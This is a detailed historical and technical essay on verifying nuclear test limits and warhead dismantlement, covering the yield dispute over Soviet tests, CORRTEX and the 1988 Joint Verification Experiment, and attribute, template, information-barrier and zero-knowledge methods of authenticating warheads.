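The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion that large, but measuring its yield was difficult. For more than a decade, American officials suspected that Soviet tests exceeded the limit. In 1988 the dispute led each country to let the other's weapons scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site.

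The choice of limit had little to do with verification. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150, and the Americans raised their offer overnight. The treaty did not take effect until 31 March 1976, which left both sides nearly two years for larger tests. Livermore's director later testified that tests just before the deadline had given his laboratory enough data to certify the MX and Trident II warheads and the B83 bomb.

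### The rock beneath the test sites

American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet tests from the magnitude of their P waves, using a formula fitted to American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The young rock deep beneath Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs more of these waves than the cold, solid, old rock beneath Semipalatinsk. Distant stations therefore record a larger magnitude for an explosion at Semipalatinsk than for an identical one in Nevada, and analysts have to subtract a correction for this bias before they use the formula.

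The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference between the sites at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. With a bias of 0.35 and the slope of 0.75 from the Semipalatinsk formula, the error in log10 Y is 0.35/0.75, or 0.47, so the estimated yield is 10^0.47, or about 2.9, times the true yield. Without a correction, a Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440 kilotons. The estimate would be 2.5 times the true yield with a bias of 0.3, and 3.4 times with a bias of 0.4. The government kept the constants in its own formula secret, so these figures are approximate, but a real test produced a similar error. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, where the deep rock is also cool, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

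Seismologists could estimate the bias without visiting the Soviet Union. Surface waves mostly miss the hot rock far below Nevada, so they compared Nevada and Soviet explosions that produced equal surface waves. The P waves from Nevada were about half as strong.

This evidence was indirect. A calibration explosion, whose yield both sides know, would have given the correction directly. The 1974 treaty required each side to hand over the yields of two tests for every geologically distinct area where it tested, but only when the treaty was ratified. The Senate withheld approval partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, so the data that might have eased their doubts did not arrive until June 1988. Many experts also questioned the value of declared yields, since the treaty gave the other side no way to check them.

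### The accusation

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that ran the American seismic network began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre needed to correct its estimates for bias. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating any Soviet test. If analysts correct only half of a 0.35 magnitude bias, a 150-kiloton test still looks like one of about 260 kilotons.

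The government increased the correction several times over the next decade. The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress repeatedly that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. By 1985 Washington had sent Moscow 13 inquiries about tests that seemed too large, and Moscow had sent Washington eight.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods gave estimates over the limit for about as many American tests. This would be expected if both countries tested right up to the limit, because about half the estimates for a true 150-kiloton explosion will be too high. Statistical studies found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit, and a group at Livermore was among the first to reach this conclusion. Its leader, Milo Nordyke,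 presented the conclusion to a Senate committee in February 1987, but two weeks later the president's report to Congress repeated the charge of Soviet violations.

The 1988 talk *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* called the charge "demonstrably false", which is too strong. The statistics make a pattern of cheating unlikely, but they can't rule out a single test somewhat above the limit.

Officials also misdescribed the random error. The State Department said seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of them would fall within that factor of the true yield. A Pentagon witness told the Senate that a test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons could, "with 95 percent probability", have an actual yield as high as 300. In fact, the chance that a 300-kiloton test would give a reading of 150 or less was about one in 40, and the chance that two such tests would both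 do so was one in 1,600. A government can't plan its cheating around random errors, because each one is as likely to make a test look larger as smaller. It could exploit a systematic error that made every test look smaller, but the error in the bias correction made Soviet tests look larger.

### How CORRTEX works

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), a method that Los Alamos had developed in the 1970s and that American weapons scientists already used on their own tests. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, explains the method in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (1988).

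A nuclear explosion turns the device and the nearby rock into a bubble of extremely hot gas, which drives a shock wave outward. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so anyone who times the shock over its first few metres can work out the yield. Scientists call this method hydrodynamic because the pressure is so high at first that the rock behaves like a fluid. Weapons scientists can also calculate a yield from the radioactive products of the explosion, but those products may reveal how the device works, and an outsider may need to know its design to interpret them.

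Weeks before the test, a crew drills a satellite hole next to the one that will hold the device. For a test near 150 kilotons, both holes are about 650 metres deep, and the bottom of the satellite hole has to be within about 10 metres of the device. The crew lowers an electrical cable into the satellite hole and surveys its path with a laser or gyroscope. A recorder at the surface then sends a pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds, and each pulse travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second.

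When the device explodes, the recorder picks up its electromagnetic pulse, which marks the starting time. The shock wave then crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the next electrical pulse reflects from the crushed point. As the shock spreads, it crushes the cable further up, so each pulse returns sooner than the one before. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of the pulse gives the remaining length of cable. A timing error of half a billionth of a second shifts the calculated position of the crushed point by only about 5 centimetres.

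Simple geometry converts the cable's length into the radius of the shock wave:

R² = d² + (L0 − L)²

Here R is the radius, d is the sideways distance from the device to the cable, L0 is the length of cable down to the point that the shock crushes first, and L is the length remaining. The recorder can store up to 4,000 readings, which give a curve of radius against time. Analysts then look for the yield that best fits the curve, using the Los Alamos Formula:

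R = 6.29 W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is in metres, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. One millisecond after the explosion, the formula puts the shock wave 15.1 metres from the centre for a yield of 150 kilotons, 15.8 metres for 195 kilotons and 17.1 metres for 300 kilotons. Doubling the yield moves the shock wave only 2 metres further out, so the analysts need to know exactly where the cable is. Lamb estimates that an error of one metre near 150 kilotons changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

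The formula is an empirical fit to past American tests, mostly in Nevada. In the rocks there, the shock wave passes through a stage when its radius hardly depends on the type of rock. For a 150-kiloton test, this stage lasts from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds after the explosion, when the shock is 11 to 24 metres out. Lamb noted that scientists did not understand why the stage exists, and that some other rocks behave very differently. The estimate also depends heavily on which readings are used. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton test in granite, a wide selection of readings gives an average of 110 kilotons, while a narrower one gives about 60. In a small test in loose sediment, the formula gave about 60 percent of the true yield.

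Test crews put the device in a long canister with measuring equipment, and this arrangement can also mislead the analysts. If the device is at one end, energy flows to the other end before the shock spreads into the rock, which can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The inspectors therefore need rules about the size of the canister, and they have to see it before the crew lowers it into the hole.

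Soviet scientists used the same principle with different sensors. Lamb names two techniques, Mis (or Miz) and Contactor. The Soviet system reportedly had a series of switches that the shock wave destroyed one after another, which gave a similar record of the shock wave's radius over time.

### How accurate each method was

The State Department expected CORRTEX to be accurate to a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. For Nevada it gave an error of 15 percent, compared with radiochemical measurements. Seismologists, meanwhile, had found ways to reduce the factor of two that officials quoted for their method. Combining independent measurements shrinks the random error. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is:

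F = exp(ln K / √Z)

Three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two therefore give a combined uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5. In Nevada, the uncertainty from P waves alone was a factor of 1.45. Surface-wave measurements were less precise, but combining them with the P waves lowered the factor to 1.33. Only calibration removes the bias, because all P-wave readings from a site share it and averaging them doesn't reduce it.

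| Method | Uncertainty factor (95 percent confidence) | Range of readings for a true 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, official figure, no calibration | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Seismic, best methods, no calibration | about 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| Seismic, best methods, after calibration | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX, Soviet site, above 50 kilotons | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX, Nevada, above 50 kilotons | 1.15 | 130 to 173 |

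CORRTEX had less evidence behind it than its official figures suggested. American scientists had used it on about 100 tests by 1988, but nearly always with the cable in the same hole as the device. The government based its uncertainty factor of 1.3 on only four trials with the cable in a satellite hole. Pound and Kent (1990), working for a contractor to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later analysed forty explosions in *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithm*. They found an uncertainty of roughly 26 percent for yields above 40 kilotons, close to the official claim.

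CORRTEX also becomes much harder to use on small tests. At 10 kilotons the cable would have to be within about 4 metres of the device, and drilling that accurately at a depth of 250 metres was at or beyond the limit of the technology. It cannot be used on secret tests, because the inspectors have to know the time and place in advance.

### Letting the other side in

Seismologists could measure a test from another continent, but CORRTEX required foreign inspectors at the test site. Drilling the holes and installing the equipment usually took eight to ten weeks, and the inspectors would have to watch. Lamb lists three risks for the host: the inspectors could learn from the preparations, the outside of the canister could reveal something about the weapon, and a detailed recording of the electromagnetic pulse would reveal sensitive facts about the device's design and performance.

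The designers reduced the last risk by building recorders that did not measure the sensitive part of the pulse. The hosts could also require the visitors to put their equipment inside a metal enclosure that blocks outside signals. The American weapons laboratories and the Energy Department studied how the rules on canisters would affect their own tests, and judged the effects manageable for the next several years. They worried most about tests of directed-energy weapons, which needed larger and more complicated equipment. On balance, the government decided it could accept Soviet inspectors in Nevada.

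In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined in. Washington declined, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. In discussions from the summer of 1986 on, Moscow pressed for a complete ban verified by seismology, while Washington pressed for CORRTEX. In April 1987 the Soviet side suggested comparing the methods in experiments at both test sites. Formal talks opened in Geneva that November, and specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories helped the diplomats there.

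### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to the experiment at their Washington summit in December 1987. The next month, 20 testing experts from each side visited the other's test site, and in March crews began drilling the holes. The two countries' foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow at the end of May. The agreement and its annex filled 105 single-spaced pages.

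The plan was for one explosion near 150 kilotons at each site. Each side could put its own sensing cables in the hole with the device and in a satellite hole, and could use recordings from five distant seismic stations belonging to the other. On 28 June the two sides exchanged yields and seismic data for five past tests each, which finally gave American seismologists some Soviet calibration data.

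The Soviet side first proposed that each country bring its own nuclear device to the other's site. Each would then have known roughly how large the explosion should be and could have checked both methods against that figure. But the hosts supplied the devices, so the visitors had no independent yield for comparison. The two sides agreed instead to treat the hydrodynamic measurement from the hole with the device as the true yield. This was a weak test of a hydrodynamic method, because any error that both cables shared would go unnoticed.

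The Americans flew their equipment to Kazakhstan in a C-5, the US Air Force's largest transport aircraft. Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, part of an online archive on cooperation between the laboratories, says a local who saw it land reportedly asked if this was war. The Soviet team in Nevada, which included specialists from both Soviet design institutes, raised its flag over the test site and worked from its own trailer.

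The American test, Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988. Press reports gave an expected yield of about 140 kilotons, and the American seismic network also estimated about 140. But the two CORRTEX readings were about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported the result under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, insisted that the yield was clearly below the limit.

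The readings were within the factor of 1.3 uncertainty that Washington claimed for Soviet sites, but they fit less well with the 15 percent it claimed for Nevada. Lamb calculated that if the true yield was 140 kilotons and the 15 percent figure was right, the chance of two readings that high was only about one in 300. The Energy Department reportedly decided to make a radiochemical measurement to settle the matter. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, claimed in 2005 that the yield had been 180 kilotons, well above any figure the press had reported at the time. An understanding accompanying the treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, so even a yield somewhat over 150 kilotons would not have counted as cheating.

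The Soviet test, Shagan, took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American team ran CORRTEX cables in both holes, but the US government chose not to collect seismic data near the site because it was promoting the hydrodynamic method. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used distant seismic recordings instead. They combined surface and body waves, using calibration curves from earlier work, and calculated a yield of 113 kilotons.

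Outsiders had trouble checking the official results because the US government refused to release the Soviet yield from the experiment or the yields of the five earlier Soviet tests. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union had given permission to release them, although the American negotiator declared that the two sides had never agreed to publish the data. A lawsuit to obtain the yields ended without success after the Soviet Union broke up.

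The scientists who took part valued the experiment for the relationships it built. In Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, Mikhailov says the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, rather than any monitoring procedure. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of VNIITF, says the experiment created the trust that the laboratories' later cooperation depended on.

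### Whether seismology was already good enough

Critics thought the Reagan administration had delayed agreement by insisting on an unnecessary instrument. The best-known critics were not independent of one another. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Lamb had contributed analysis to it. Paine had advised Senator Edward Kennedy, and by 1993 he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, the private group that had put seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. But the study's advisory panel included scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, who did not necessarily endorse its conclusions.

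Their technical argument was that calibrated seismic stations could match CORRTEX. Calibration would require on-site measurements of one or two explosions, which the Soviet Union had accepted by December 1987. Once the stations were calibrated, inspectors would not need to attend every large test. Lamb also questioned the need for such precision. Even with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 164-kiloton test has one chance in four of appearing to comply, and the administration had not explained what it would gain by reducing the error further.

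The political argument was that CORRTEX suited people who did not want a complete test ban. The method is useless for verifying a ban, so long negotiations about it kept attention on a high limit that barely constrained either side's weapons. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to avoid tighter limits saw the method's shortcomings as "virtues". White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

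The administration replied that remote seismic estimates were too inaccurate for effective verification. The abstract of *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, puts the case in almost the same words. Officials argued that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory and were extrapolating from tests in different rock, and that CORRTEX would reduce the error without exposing weapons secrets. They also thought violations mattered more than in 1974. The Pentagon witness Robert Barker argued that most Soviet long-range missile warheads now had yields in the 500-kiloton range, so a secret test at 300 to 450 kilotons could have real military value.

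The complaint about missing data was fair, but the administration had helped cause the problem. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Moscow seemed willing to accept them, but the White House rejected the idea. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that such stations would serve "no practical purpose" for comparison with CORRTEX. Its witnesses also called the Office of Technology Assessment's study "flawed" but did not supply technical evidence when the committee asked for it.

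Later data favoured the seismologists. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A seismic array in Norway had recorded Lg waves, which travel through the crust, from four of those tests, and the yields estimated from these waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. The sample was small and the published yields were the Soviet government's own, but the tests took place at the site in dispute.

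The charge of delay is harder to prove. President Carter had withdrawn the 1974 and 1976 treaties from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to the weaker agreements, so several years of the delay had nothing to do with CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine also suspect, though they call it speculation, that the Soviet weapons laboratories welcomed the method as a way to relieve pressure at home for a complete ban. But the Reagan administration clearly kept pressing for on-site measurement, and repeating its accusation, after the Livermore group had told the Senate that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

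### The 1990 protocols

The two governments signed new verification protocols to the 1974 and 1976 treaties on 1 June 1990. The weapons-test protocol gave each side the right to make hydrodynamic measurements of the other's tests above 50 kilotons, the level Washington had demanded. Inspectors could also take rock samples, look at the canister and see how the crew placed it. The protocols kept a role for seismology, since on-site measurements would help calibrate distant seismic stations.

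In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the earlier accusation, telling Congress only that "past evidence suggested" Soviet tests above the limit. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September, and they entered into force on 11 December.

The Soviet Union carried out its last test on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaties took effect, and Russia has not announced a test since. American inspectors therefore never had a Soviet test to measure under the treaties, though their government had sought that right for seven years. The United States carried out more than a dozen further tests before Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, so in practice the protocols opened only the American site to inspection.

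## Confirming that an object is a warhead without revealing its design

The CORRTEX recorders could ignore the sensitive part of a test's electromagnetic pulse because it wasn't needed to work out the yield. The same approach doesn't work for authenticating warheads, because the radiation that identifies a warhead also depends on its design.

In *Transparency in Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, edited by Zarimpas (2003), Oleg Bukharin cites American laboratory experts to explain what one detailed recording of a warhead's gamma rays can reveal. The strength of the signal sets a lower limit on the mass of plutonium, and the mix of decay products shows when it was last purified. The background between the peaks helps indicate the thickness of the material around the core. Russian law treats the isotopic mix of its weapons plutonium as secret, although the United States released its own in 1964.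 Richard Garwin, an American physicist who worked on the first hydrogen bomb, writes in the same book that the two countries might eventually be willing to show each other such data. But releasing the data to an international body could help other states build weapons.

### Attributes and templates

The laboratories developed two ways to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. One checks that a declared object has a general property, called an attribute, such as a plutonium mass above a threshold. In the other, an instrument compares the object's radiation signature with a template, the recorded signature of a trusted warhead.

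An attribute check tests an object against an agreed list of properties, with a threshold for each, so it needs no reference warhead or stored secrets. Choosing the thresholds is difficult, because one close to the true value reveals that value, while a loose one accepts too many objects. Garwin supposes that some warheads contain 4 kilograms of plutonium and others 6. The threshold must then be well below 4 kilograms, or genuine warheads would fail. But a state could turn two of its 6-kilogram cores into three 4-kilogram ones, and all three would pass.

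The list can also be incomplete. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) point out in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that an object might have every attribute on the list without being a warhead. They divide fakes into isotopic hoaxes, which have the right shape but use cheaper material, such as plutonium from power reactors, and geometric hoaxes, which contain the right material in a form that would not work as a weapon.

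Templates are much harder to fool, since a fake has to reproduce the whole signature instead of a few general properties. They also don't require a definition of a warhead. But inspectors have to be sure that the reference object is genuine, because if it is a fake, every matching fake will pass. The usual proposal is for inspectors to arrive unannounced at a missile base, pick a deployed warhead at random and keep it under joint guard from then on. This assumes that a state would not arm its missiles with dummies. Vavrek and colleagues leave open how to guarantee that the reference is genuine, because a full answer requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

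The stored template is also a detailed secret that both sides must guard for years, the host to keep it from being disclosed and the inspector to keep it from being swapped. American laboratories favoured templates until 1999, when they switched most of their effort to attributes. Officials urgently needed a way to check plutonium going into a new Russian storage site at Mayak, in the Urals, and American experts disagreed about how to create templates and store them safely.

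### What the instruments measure

Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at particular energies, measured in kiloelectronvolts (keV). Gamma spectrometry counts the rays that arrive at each energy and plots them as a graph with a peak for each emission. A germanium detector separates peaks that are only a few keV apart. A sodium iodide detector blurs them together, but it is simpler to use and good enough for many templates.

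Weapons plutonium is mostly plutonium-239 with about 6 percent plutonium-240, whereas plutonium from power reactors contains far more plutonium-240. Both isotopes emit gamma rays between 635 and 660 keV. Software compares the heights of their peaks in the gamma-ray spectrum, corrects for how often each isotope emits each ray, and calculates the ratio of the two isotopes. Because the energies are so close, shielding absorbs the rays about equally, and the ratio can be measured through a container wall.

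Gamma rays are much less useful for finding the mass. Plutonium is so dense that it absorbs most of the rays from its own interior, so those that reach the detector come mostly from near the surface. Neutrons escape more easily. A plutonium-240 nucleus sometimes splits without any outside trigger and releases several neutrons at once, which plutonium-239 hardly ever does. A neutron multiplicity counter surrounds the object with detector tubes and records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes.

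Neutron multiplicity counting uses neutron counts to separate three unknown quantities: the rate of spontaneous splitting, the number of extra splits those neutrons cause on their way out, and the number of neutrons from other reactions. The spontaneous splitting rate gives the effective plutonium-240 mass, which is the amount of plutonium-240 that would produce that rate. IAEA inspectors use a related method on civilian plutonium.

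Dividing this mass by the plutonium-240 fraction gives the total:

total plutonium = effective plutonium-240 mass / plutonium-240 fraction

Suppose the neutron counter measures 240 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma detector shows that this isotope makes up 6 percent of the plutonium. The object then contains 240/0.06 = 4,000 grams of plutonium. If the two sides have agreed on a minimum mass of 500 grams and a maximum ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.1, the object passes both checks, because a fraction of 6 percent means a ratio of about 0.064. The instrument reports only "pass", not the measurements or the calculated mass. An object with 600 grams or 6 kilograms of the same plutonium would give the same result.

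The threshold has to stay fixed. If inspectors could change it and measure again, each answer would halve the range of possible masses. Eight measurements would narrow a range of 0 to 8 kilograms to one about 30 grams wide.

Highly enriched uranium, the other main weapons material, is harder to recognise. Its gamma rays at 186 keV are weak, and a large, dense component absorbs most of them. Bukharin reports that by 2001 nobody had found a usable attribute for the uranium-235 itself. American researchers looked instead for uranium-232, a contaminant that forms in reactors and whose decay chain produces a very penetrating gamma ray at 2,615 keV. American enrichment plants had processed uranium recovered from reactor fuel, so all their highly enriched uranium contained traces of it. But some Russian plants may have used only fresh uranium, and a genuine component made from their uranium would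 fail the test.

Templates can avoid this problem. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes uranium components, fired neutrons from a californium source into each object and recorded the timing of the radiation that came back. The method could detect a difference of about 4 percent in the amount of nuclear material.

### The information barrier

An information barrier combines hardware, software and procedures to keep secret measurements inside an instrument and let out only a simple result, such as pass or fail. The designers put the detectors and computers in a shielded enclosure so that no radio signal could carry data out. They used memory that goes blank when the power is off, and limited the display to a few lights or words. They also added an automatic "watchdog" that cuts the power if someone opens a hatch or the software malfunctions. Procedures cover what the hardware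 can't, such as requiring visitors to pass through a metal detector before they enter the room.

Even the way the instrument operates can leak information. If a detector ran until it had collected enough counts, the time it took would show how strongly the object radiated, and an inspector who knew the distance could estimate the object's size. The Los Alamos engineers therefore fixed the time and the distance. To keep the measurement accurate, they fitted the front of the gamma detector with a tungsten iris that opened or closed automatically to suit the source.

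The barrier protects the host, but the inspector gets only a green light and cannot see why it came on. The laboratories have spent as much time on how either side can trust the electronics as they have on the physics.

### Field Test 34

In 1967 the US government ran an exercise, Field Test 34, to measure how much secret information Soviet inspectors would learn if they verified dismantlement by watching Americans take warheads apart. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo describe it in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010), a study for VERTIC, a London non-profit that specialises in verification.

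The organisers sent 72 objects, 40 real weapons and 32 fakes, through four American nuclear plants. The 26 inspectors, all men and nearly all serving military officers, had to judge whether each object was real. They had some background in weapons or chemistry and ten days of extra training. The organisers gave them four levels of access and counted the classified facts exposed at each. The organisers did not try to hide anything, because they wanted to know how much classified information the inspections would expose.

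| Access to the weapons | Classified facts exposed while inspecting them | Correct calls, real or fake |
|---|---|---|
| Outside only: weight, dimensions, centre of gravity | 2 | 48 percent |
| Also a look through open access doors, and Geiger counters | 4 | 68 percent |
| Also photographs, neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 6 | 75 percent |
| Also X-ray images | 58 | 80 percent |

At the lowest level of access, the inspectors did worse than if they had called every object real, which would have been right 56 percent of the time. Looking through the access doors and using a Geiger counter improved accuracy the most and exposed few secrets. X-rays added only five points of accuracy while exposing nearly ten times as many secrets. Over the whole exercise, which included tours of the plants and the disposal of parts, the number of classified facts exposed rose from 34 at the lowest level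 to 112 at the highest. The final report concluded that inspectors would need complete access to be reasonably certain that the weapons were genuine.

The organisers also cheated when the inspectors analysed the recovered plutonium and uranium. They doctored samples and adjusted laboratory instruments by remote control, 187 times in all. Inspectors caught seven of these attempts, mostly because equipment had failed or laboratory staff had made mistakes. Three scientists from Y-12 tried to spot 12 of them and missed them all. The report recommended that inspectors control the equipment for such analyses, preferably in their own laboratories. Inspectors could not do this with a warhead whose design was secret, so later designers turned to information barriers.

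### From the Black Sea to Los Alamos

The first foreign scientists to measure radiation from an operational warhead used no barrier. In July 1989 the Soviet Academy of Sciences invited a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, the American group that had earlier put seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. The Soviet government wanted limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but the US government said nobody could verify such limits. It discouraged the trip because it feared the Soviets would expect to board an American ship in return.

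The Americans placed a germanium detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a warhead inside a missile in its launch tube and ran it for about 20 minutes. The spectrum clearly showed plutonium-239 and uranium-235, and contained signs of uranium-232, which indicated that some of the uranium had been through a reactor. Cliff and colleagues report that most analysts think this single reading revealed neither the yield nor any sensitive design details. Thomas Cochran, who led the team, said they deliberately took only one because readings at several distances might have revealed the positions of the warhead's two stages.

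Soviet scientists tried to detect the warhead from further away. Sodium iodide detectors on a passing ship gave poor results. Neutron detectors on helicopters flying 30 and 80 metres from the cruiser found a neutron source and located it in the right part of the ship, but could not identify the type of warhead. The experiment showed that a close measurement could confirm weapons material on a ship whose owners wanted the test to succeed and had not tried to hide anything. The two governments left these missiles out of START and settled for annual declarations and a separate limit of 880 missiles.

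Also in 1989, Brookhaven National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory that doesn't design weapons, demonstrated one of the first information barriers. Its Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET) connected a germanium detector to a computer with no permanent memory, so no data remained after the system produced a result. American scientists showed CIVET to Russian experts at Oak Ridge in 1997.

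In 1999, Sandia built a portable attribute instrument, the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS), and tested it at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads. According to Seager's slides for a US–UK workshop, *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007), the battery-powered instrument used a single germanium detector to check the plutonium's mass and isotope ratio. A "red" processor collected and analysed the secret radiation spectrum. A separate "black" processor handled the keypad and the display, which could show only yes, no or failure.

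TRADS estimated the mass from gamma rays alone, so it could find only a minimum mass. Seager acknowledged that the parties might have to set the threshold considerably below the true mass, the weakness Garwin criticised. A neutron counter would have narrowed the gap but made the instrument bigger.

Los Alamos built that larger system and demonstrated it to a Russian delegation in August 2000. It combined two germanium detectors, a neutron multiplicity counter and an information barrier. The designers wanted to show that they could measure a real weapon component without revealing secrets, and to persuade the Russians that an inspecting country could check the system thoroughly. It tested six attributes:

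- Presence of plutonium: the gamma spectrum had to contain several characteristic peaks, well above the background.
- Isotopic ratio: plutonium-240 had to be less than a tenth of plutonium-239.
- Mass: at least 500 grams. The US government had already made it public that every American plutonium core contains at least this much, so passing gave nothing away.
- Absence of oxide: weapon cores are metal. The system reported oxide only if it found both a gamma peak from oxygen at 871 keV and too many stray neutrons.
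- Age: the makers had to have purified the plutonium before 1 January 1997.
- Symmetry: the neutron counts in eight groups of tubes round the object could not differ from their average by more than 15 percent.

The age test relies on the decay of plutonium-241 into americium-241. Chemists remove the americium when they purify plutonium, and it then starts to build up again. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, and americium-241 decays much more slowly. In August 2000, plutonium purified on the cut-off date would have had about 19 americium-241 atoms for every 100 remaining plutonium-241 atoms. A higher ratio meant that the plutonium had been purified before the cut-off, so it could not have been made later and presented as old weapons stock.

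After starting and calibrating the system, the Americans measured two unclassified samples in an open mode that let the visitors see how the system worked. One was an uneven arrangement of plutonium plates with a high plutonium-240 content, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Each was expected to fail at least one of the six tests. The operators then switched to secure mode and measured a real weapon component. They let the Russians choose which earlier sample to measure again in secure mode, and the Russians chose the oxide. Finally, they demonstrated the watchdog, which shut the system down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and invited the visitors to examine the equipment.

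The repeat measurement was the most useful part for the Russian visitors because they could compare a result from behind the barrier with results they had already seen. But the Americans had built the system, written the software and supplied every object, and the Russians did not bring a fake to test whether it would pass. The demonstration showed that measurements of six attributes could work together with a barrier on one real component.

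Sandia returned to templates in 2000 and 2001 with the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which had a similar barrier. TRIS used a sodium iodide detector and sorted gamma rays into 16 energy bands. Its software ignored two bands and gave less weight to others that change as plutonium ages, because otherwise a genuine warhead would match its own template less closely over time.

Garwin reproduces the results of comparing 15 kinds of object with 15 templates. Eight were pits (the plutonium cores of warheads), five were complete weapons, and two were secondaries (the fusion stages of hydrogen bombs). The score for each comparison would be about 1 if the object and template differed only by random counting errors. Every object scored below 2 against its own template and above 2, often in the hundreds, against the others, except for two pits so alike that the instrument could not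 tell them apart. But one pit scored between 26 and 47 against its own template when one of the two measurements was taken inside an extra shipping container. A template therefore has to include the packaging, and an honest host could fail by changing the container.

All these trials used Sandia's or Los Alamos's instruments on American objects. The Russian laboratories did their own research under contracts with American ones, including work on methods that don't measure radiation. VNIIEF studied whether a hammer tap on a container, a magnetic field or the heat from radioactive decay could give each object a recognisable signature. VNIITF worked on detecting the chemical explosives around a warhead's core, which are a strong sign of a weapon because factories otherwise keep explosives and radioactive material apart for safety. It found that vapour detectors work badly on HMX, the explosive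 in many modern warheads. These methods were still at an early stage in 2001. American work also continued, and NTI's list of reports, *Information Protection & Information Barriers*, includes a 2009 Los Alamos design for a third-generation attribute system.

### Comparing objects without recording them

An information barrier collects secret design information and then keeps it hidden. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed an instrument that would never collect that information. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built and tested the main parts at Princeton, as described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

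The method sends a beam of neutrons through an object onto a row of detectors. The resulting image would normally reveal the design, because dense parts block more neutrons. The Princeton detectors are glass tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay, so a second exposure adds to the first, and they can be counted without electronics.

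Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each tube to the number of neutrons that the warhead will block at that position. Suppose the empty beam would make 1,200 bubbles in a tube, and the neutrons that pass through one part of the warhead would make 400. The host preloads that tube with 800 bubbles, so it ends the inspection with 1,200. Every other tube also ends at about 1,200, the count the inspector would have got with nothing in the beam. If the inspected object instead lets through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles at that position, the tube ends at 1,300, which shows that the object differs from the warhead.

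The random scatter in the combined bubble count doesn't reveal how much of the total of 1,200 came from the preload and how much from the warhead. Bubble counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the sum of two Poisson counts is another Poisson count. The scatter therefore depends only on the total.

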